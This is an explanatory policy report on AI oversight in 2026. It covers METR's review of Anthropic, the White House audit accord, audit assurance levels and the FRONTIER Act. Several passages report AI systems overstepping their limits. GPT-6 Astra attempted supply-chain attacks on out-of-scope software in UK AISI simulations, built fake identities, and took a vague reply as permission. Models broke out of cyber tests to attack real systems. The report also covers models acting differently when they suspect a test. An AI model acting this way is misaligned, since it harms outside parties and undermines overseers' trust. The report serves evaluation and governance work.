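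METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They didn't try the unreleased models or ask to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it had expected.

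The estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
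| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

These ranges are wide for a number that people will compare with a threshold of two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is larger. At 1.1 there would be hardly any speed-up to explain, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR based its overall judgement partly on other evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed.

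METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight. Even if they were right, training runs or a shortage of good ideas could still slow the company as a whole.

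METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so the public can't check most of the findings. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

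Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how one company did it could help its rivals do the same, and people who worry about the pace of progress should be glad to keep that account private. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material was withheld for each purpose. METR itself thought that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

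Anthropic did not dispute the result. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because disclosure risked speeding up other labs. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

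*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, left out some of the finding's qualifications. It summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. It is much less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run.

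### The British institute and GPT-6 Astra

Some of the most detailed public test results on American models come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It names the models it tests and publishes reports on them, which CAISI appears to have stopped doing for leading American models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes testing the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both models broke through what the institute calls its hardest test of this kind so far.

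When the institute publishes its own reports, it decides what to emphasize. Anthropic made that decision when it put the institute's finding about Mythos 5 under a reassuring headline in its system card.

Over the summer, models from several companies broke out of cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. One of these incidents happened in July at the institute, which published a report on it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines what Anthropic's model did in that incident. The institute then built a safer test of how readily OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would do something similar, and published its report on the model in September.

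In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model a hacking exercise with a specified target. They told it which parts of the network were in scope and started it at a point where every previous attempt had failed. Internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident, but there was no real network. Other AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the servers, websites and people Astra interacted with. The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times.

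The evaluators were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which a hacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. In a typical run where Astra attempted one, it found an open-source project that the target relied on, wrote malicious code for it and tried to create a false identity on GitHub, where programmers share code. It then submitted the code to the project's maintainer, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to build trust.

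In UK AISI simulations of supply-chain attacks, GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The older GPT-5.5 never did so, though it was tested on fewer scenarios. The rates might have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to get past a simulated CAPTCHA.

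The researchers designed the scenarios to elicit attacks on strangers' software, so these figures don't estimate how often Astra attempts such attacks in ordinary use. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, and they think the filters would have stopped much of it. The test measured what the model would try, which is useful to know in case the filters fail, but OpenAI's customers get the model and the filters together.

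Astra may also have guessed that it was in a simulation. Its chain of thought often included doubts about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave these doubts as a reason for going ahead. Such remarks were more common than in the older models, which might explain part of the increase. Souly and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one case, it miscounted a 64-character code as having 63 characters and concluded that the code was fake.

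Some of the gap between the models' rates of 6.3% and 29.2% could also reflect skill, because a more capable model will get further through a difficult attack than a less capable one that is equally willing. The researchers also found that Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in the ten scenarios that had provoked it most, which might count in its favour. The two older models never asked. Astra always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as a yes.

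When the researchers clarified the instructions by adding a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Developers could add such a line immediately, though the four remaining attacks are concerning given the explicit prohibition.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says the model is "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and "a significant step forward in model alignment". The British results are compatible with this, because OpenAI was reporting a broad set of tests, and Astra could behave better than its predecessor overall but worse in this one respect. But a customer planning to let the model run unattended on security work would want to know about the exception, and would not have guessed it from OpenAI's summary.

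UK AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation for this work. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says that the institute tested the model before its public release, with the classifiers off. The researchers also had access to Astra's full chain of thought. METR gives its readers more information than UK AISI does about the developer's control over publication, since UK AISI's report does not say whether OpenAI could have redacted the report or blocked its release.

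### Reviews by invitation

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to audits than anything the federal government does in this field. METR compares the company's claims with evidence that the public can't see, then publishes its conclusion. In these reviews, it has corrected a survey result, shown that a published number was less certain than it looked, and given readers a better reason to believe that a risk was low.

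Each of these reviews depended on the company's permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges concludes that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it reviews, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

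Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its autumn findings, which count against the idea that METR is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. The findings don't resolve the point about authority, because Anthropic decided which requests for information to grant and which evidence the public could see, and it had the right to refuse to take part at all.

Greater openness about the evidence would reduce the need to trust anyone's judgement, including METR's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. On this view, a trusted insider's conclusion is a poor substitute for evidence that other researchers can debate. The acceleration assessment illustrates the problem, because experts who doubt METR's figure of two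 can't examine most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

Voluntary review can also hurt the reputation of the company that invites it. Anthropic has invited a lot of scrutiny, so its miscounted answers, weak arguments and overconfident sentences are now public. A company that invited none might look better to a casual reader because it would have no such record. If Anthropic decided the embarrassment wasn't worth it, it could end METR's access, and California's law would only require it to describe in its next transparency report how far outside evaluators had been involved.

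## Auditors hired by the companies

Supporters of private auditing want every frontier AI developer to routinely hire an independent firm to check its safety practices, as companies already do for their accounts. Developers would continue the audits even if the last report was unfavorable. Six companies promised a light version of this at the White House in September 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a much more demanding version, in which auditors see confidential records and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

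### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's broad term for AI, so the accord covers the models that companies sell today.

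The text is about a page long. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or get access in unintended ways.
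2. **An internal review team.** These employees check that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent board committee.** Its members receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

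Large banks manage risk in a similar way, so the structure is well tried, even if the thing it has to control is not.

The accord uses the word "should", but some coverage used stronger language. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency story, reported that the document "mandates" the layers. The signatories did write that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone required it, and that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

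People at the signing disagreed about how much the accord achieved. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

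How much confidence the public should have depends on what the companies ask their external auditors to do. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer builds a filter to block questions about nerve agents and it blocks them, the auditor can report success even if the filter lets through questions about dangerous viruses.

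An auditor could also complete this assignment without reading a system card. The work still overlaps considerably with checking public claims, because system cards describe safeguards, and an auditor who finds a broken safeguard may also have found a false statement. But the four layers don't require anyone to compare the findings with the company's claims. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" weakens the commitment further, since an evaluator might test a model for two weeks and never see the company's records.

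### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, met the six companies. The White House then published a short timetable. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the timetable. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also covers the roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

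| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, and draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

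The auditors arrive up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have nothing to audit against. They could use the time to learn how the company works. The board committee may also meet to review compliance before any auditor has reported to it.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A signatory could meet its commitment to hire an auditor by signing a contract on December 31. The published commitments also don't specify which models or parts of the company an auditor must examine, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report, and they set no penalty for missing a deadline.

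A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary schemes, including Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would run a similar risk. The risk would be much lower for a developer that hired an auditor but gave it very little to do. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, knows what the companies agreed to because he was at the December meeting.

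On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and approves of the choice of assessors. But he points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access, and that these agreements fall short of that.

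Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and could presumably count one of them as its auditor. The other four signatories do not appear to have named an auditor by early December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The body would reportedly test advanced models before companies deploy them (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

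Such a body could supply the common standards that the accord lacks. However, The Information reports that the companies plan to run it without government oversight. FINRA, the model for the body, answers to the SEC, which must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

### A more demanding kind of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Not all of his co-authors endorse every claim in the paper.

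Brundage and colleagues would have an auditor verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This suits public claims much better than the accord's test of whether controls operate as intended. A developer could pass that test with a weak filter that worked as intended, but an auditor who compared the filter with industry practice would have to report that it was weak. Commercial claims get less attention, since an advertised score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, would mostly fall outside a safety and security audit.

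The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack.
- **Unintended behaviour**, which includes a model pursuing the wrong goal as well as ordinary unreliability that harms users or other people.
- **Information security**, meaning the theft of a model or of users' data, or tampering with them.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as people becoming addicted to AI or a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

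The accord's examples come mostly from the first two categories. Florida's allegations that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm belong in the fourth, and an auditor working only from the accord's list might never investigate that kind of harm.

Auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its software. This is meant to avoid "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models, so an auditor who examined only the products on sale would have had no reason to look at those models.

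An audit of this kind needs a lot of access. Depending on its purpose, the auditor might interview staff and examine a model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company allocates computing power, and the records of its safety decisions. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another proposal is to use AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. That would help only if the auditor could trust the AI, which the company under audit may have built.

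To keep their findings current, auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the company's products for changes in behavior.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit supports, since two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the company without verifying it.

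| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, with information that comes largely from the company | Much of what the company says about the system and itself | Mainly how that system behaves |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the company as well as its systems | Less of what the company says | How well the company manages its risks overall, with moderate confidence |
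| AAL-3 | The relevant systems, processes and risks across the company | Little, though a determined deception might still succeed | The same, with much more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect any significant deception | Nothing that could hide one | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor |

The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommends that level as a starting point for frontier AI in general. It calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the paper recommends research and trial audits to make them so.

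Practice has changed since the paper was written in January 2026. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data and staff interviews, which looks more like AAL-2. But Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for information, and METR examined only one question, while an AAL-2 audit would have to cover the company's risks much more broadly.

### One claim at each level

A developer might write in a system card that its safeguards block attempts to use its model to make biological weapons. Those safeguards might include training the model to refuse such requests, filters that scan questions and answers, and staff who close suspicious accounts. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose many of their own methods, so the details would vary, but each level of audit could establish something different about the developer's claim.

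An AAL-1 auditor might get a few weeks to test the model with its safeguards on, along with a description of how they work. Specialists would try to trick the model into giving dangerous help. If they failed, the auditor could conclude that this version had resisted skilled attackers for that long. The auditor would be relying on the company's word that customers get the same version and that the filters cover every route they use to reach it. The finding could also soon be out of date, as would have happened when Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new filter.

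An AAL-2 auditor could ask for the records behind the sentence, such as records of the company's own attempts to break its safeguards, a sample of conversations the filters flagged, and a list of customers the company exempts from filtering. The auditor could then ask the staff who run the filters what goes wrong with them. This might reveal that the filters were off for some business customers, or that the company had run two tests and published the better result. If the auditor found no such problems, they could conclude that the safeguards existed, covered the products the company said they covered, and had performed as reported. The auditor would still be assuming that the records were genuine and reasonably complete.

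At AAL-3 the auditor would rely much less on records selected by employees. It might draw its own samples from the live systems and install software that raised an alarm whenever someone switched off a filter. It would also look for ways around the safeguards, such as an unfiltered copy of the model that staff use internally or security weak enough to let someone steal the model. A good result would mean the safeguards had worked across the company for months, not just on the day of the test. A company determined to deceive the auditor might still run another copy of the model on computers the auditor didn't know about.

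An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule that out as well. The auditor would probably need to account for all the company's computers that could run the model and confirm what had run on them, without learning more of the company's secrets than necessary. The auditor could then conclude that the company was not hiding anything significant about its safeguards. No one can do this reliably for a frontier developer today.

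Even an AAL-4 audit could not guarantee that the safeguards would block all misuse. The levels measure how far an auditor can trust the evidence, and a company can be completely honest about a safeguard that an attacker later defeats. An audit at any level could therefore reach a favorable or unfavorable conclusion, and a customer who hears only that a developer "passed an AAL-2 audit" learns little without knowing what the auditor concluded.

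### Why a company would agree

Most of the recommendations are meant to give developers a reason to be audited. The most direct incentive is government procurement. Agencies would require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence, and a developer that refused an audit would lose the sale.

Insurance could have a similar effect, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster has good reason to ask for an audit before it sets a price. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly. They also want any frontier developer that sells to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

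The American testing company now called UL is an encouraging precedent. Fire insurers backed it in the 1890s, when electrical wiring was new and often burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, and many retailers and local building codes now call for its mark. UL had some advantages over an AI auditor, because a lamp does not change after the test and insurers can use records of fires to set premiums. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

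Auditors also need legal protection. Someone who tries to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use, and perhaps computer crime laws, even if the purpose is to report the weakness. Proposed safe harbours would shield auditors and researchers from legal action over good-faith work. The protection would cover only auditors who followed established best practice, so that careless ones could not use it to escape responsibility.

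Customers and insurers would also need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An auditor endorsed in computer security, for example, might have to bring in another firm to judge biological risks.

A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could hold them accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards.

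The accord provides for nothing of this kind. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points to what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors, but the question is still a good one. If an auditor approves a company's controls and they fail two months later, someone should find out whether the auditor did the work badly, and no one is currently responsible for doing so.

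None of the paper's eight recommendations would require a developer to accept an audit unless it wanted something in return, such as a government contract. This keeps the proposal flexible, but the incentives would have the least effect on developers that do not need government customers or much insurance.

### The case for hired auditors

Private evaluators already have much of the relevant skill. METR and Apollo Research have spent years learning to test models that may behave differently when their input looks like a test, and few government offices could quickly build a team with that skill. CAISI has some of the same expertise, but it is small, and the administration can tell it what not to publish. A private auditor would not need the administration's permission to publish, but it might need permission from its client.

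If the six companies keep to their timetable, they will also have external auditors a full year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. Contracts are easier to change than statutes, which matters because a test that is difficult for AI models in spring may be too easy by autumn. The auditors and companies could find out which kinds of access work, and legislators could then copy those. The signatories left that possibility open when they wrote about turning the accord's steps into law.

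Confidentiality may be the best argument for having companies hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers, whom they pay to break into their systems. A developer may worry that documents it gives to a government agency will leak, reach a prosecutor or be released through a records request, but it can sue a private auditor that breaks a confidentiality agreement. If that reassures the developer enough to show the auditor more, the auditor might give the public a more accurate conclusion, even if the public never sees the evidence.

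These advantages depend on having enough auditors. If each claim took as much work as METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, one person would need more than four years to check the eight claims behind the company's August risk rating. Many claims would be easier to check, but six companies now need auditors by the same date, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use METR. Brundage and colleagues list expanding auditing quickly without lowering its quality among the most urgent problems. Accounting and cybersecurity firms could supply people faster than the specialist nonprofits can, and they would be good at checking records, but they would have more to learn about how to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

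The firms may also be unable to keep their methods current. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Who picks the examiner and the questions

Under the accord, a company can choose its auditor and decide what the auditor examines, and a company that does both would usually pass. It can hire a lenient firm, or hire a strict one and direct it to the controls that work best. If the auditor is critical, the company can choose another the next year. After each audit, the company could truthfully announce that an independent expert had found its controls operating as intended.

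Supporters can reply that concern for its reputation limits which auditors a company will choose. OpenAI chose assessors whom even a critic like Mowshowitz considers good. If it had picked an unknown firm with no experience of AI, reporters and customers would have asked why. This argument is reasonable for the most closely watched companies, but weaker when a company does not disclose the auditor's name or assignment, which the accord's published terms seem to allow.

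The choice of evaluator has also become political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The concern has some merit, since evaluators who share a view of the dangers may also overlook the same things. But it also gives a company that wants a more lenient evaluator a respectable reason to pass over some of the most experienced ones.

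Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Auditors would set their own criteria and could widen an audit if they found something worrying. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. The published report would state the audit's scope and level of assurance, so readers could see whether the auditor had examined the whole company or only a single filter chosen to reflect well on it.

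These rules would deal with most of the objection about the questions and some of the objection about the examiner, but only if someone enforced them, and the proposed auditor of auditors does not exist. Until it does, a company can adopt only the rules it likes. The company also decides what to tell outsiders. If an auditor hired under the accord finds that a safeguard has failed, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but customers who read about that safeguard in the system card may never learn that it failed.

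## Licensed auditors required by federal law

Some members of Congress want compulsory audits by government-licensed auditors to replace voluntary ones like those in the White House accord. Private organisations would still do the technical work, so the government would not need a large testing staff of its own. The members' bills call these auditors "independent verification organizations", or IVOs.

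Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will not license the auditors. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the law the state enacted this year only directs a legislative commission to study the idea. The most detailed plans are in Congress, where one group of House members put forward two versions in the summer of 2026, but neither is law.

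### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. They asked for comments before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft also covered AI education, layoffs and cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

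A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have had to hire an IVO to audit it every six months. The IVO would have checked whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its precautions against catastrophe were good enough. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, an IVO could have reported that a developer's promises were too weak even if the developer had kept them.

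The company would have had to give the IVO unredacted material, though the company could have imposed reasonable security rules. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would have licensed the IVOs. It could have ordered extra audits, for example to check an earlier finding or follow up on a serious incident.

The draft would have given CAISI a basis in law for the first time and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. But CAISI's new powers would have expired after three years. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

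### Three tiers of developer

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The six sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same framework. It leaves out the earlier bill's sections on education and jobs, its money for CAISI and its protections for whistleblowers, and adds a power to suspend dangerous models. The new bill does not mention CAISI, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs instead.

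The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties that start at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A transparency report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
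| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, federal registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones. Companies that invest heavily before they earn much can meet the spending test, but a company must meet both tests to move up a tier. A laboratory could therefore spend $3 billion on a powerful model, sell nothing, and be required to publish a transparency report but not to undergo an audit.

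The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which may prove to be a mistake because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A dangerous model may one day need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could then extend the law to its developer.

### What the two kinds of auditor do

The auditor who reviews a large developer each year would do much the same job as an auditor in Illinois. The auditor needs no licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, but the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

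This auditor would have a right of access to the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the work. The company could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on company premises without taking notes. The auditor would then report whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety framework, explain any material departures from it, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

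A very large developer would also need an IVO to judge whether its framework, management and monitoring are adequate. The assessment would also cover models that only the company's staff use, such as the experimental ones behind the attack on Hugging Face.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any material limit on what the IVO could see. Anthropic was free to refuse METR's requests for information, but a very large developer that refused an IVO something it reasonably needed could owe up to $1 million a day. This kind of access looks closest to what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls AAL-2.

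The standard the IVO would apply is the weakest part of this design. The IVO must decide whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an IVO thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is 100 lives. If the company can plausibly predict that the model will speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives, the model seems to pass, even if a cheap filter would remove most of the danger. A stricter standard would require the company to have taken every reasonable precaution. The IVO would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which safety evaluators don't usually do.

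The Under Secretary's rules could make the standard more precise. They must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write them.

### What an IVO has to lose

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

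That last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems. It might also encourage the IVO to report every conceivable weakness, as companies list every risk in a prospectus, which would make the serious weaknesses harder to find.

The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a disaster caused by a model it assessed, unless a victim can show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Investors, by contrast, can sue accountants who certify false accounts in a prospectus. One argument for the immunity is that a small nonprofit could not pay for a disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. But the immunity leaves loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for a careless IVO. The bill also forbids IVOs to knowingly make material misrepresentations, but sets no fine for doing so.

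The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed IVOs and assess whether there were enough of them and how independent they were of AI companies. The office could recommend changes but could not discipline an IVO. Review from outside the Commerce Department would still be useful, because the Under Secretary would be reluctant to admit that the department had licensed bad auditors.

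### The power to suspend a model

If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict or suspend the model, including its development and its use inside the company. The bill sets roughly the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the state laws.

The Secretary could quickly issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court. Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and could go to prison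 for up to ten years if they broke it wilfully.

The Secretary could use this power against any frontier developer, but only very large developers would have an IVO with a duty to report dangers. For the others, the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, tips or the government's own tests.

This would also become the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would have prevented June's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since that would depend on whether the underlying concern was an imminent catastrophe. A future administration could avoid the limit by giving another reason.

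### One developer, worked through

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has earned $7 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development. It would count as very large, so it would need both a yearly compliance auditor and an IVO. The bill does not appear to stop one firm from doing both jobs.

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the developer would need a compliance auditor within a year. It might not need an IVO until much later, because that duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for new clients. If that licence came in January 2028, the developer would have until January 2029. The duty would never begin if the Under Secretary never issued such a licence.

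By 2029 the developer has an IVO and is releasing a new model. Its transparency report includes the sentence "We monitor every copy of this model that works inside our company." The IVO compares a list of running AI agents with the monitoring logs and finds that agents in training went unmonitored for 120 days.

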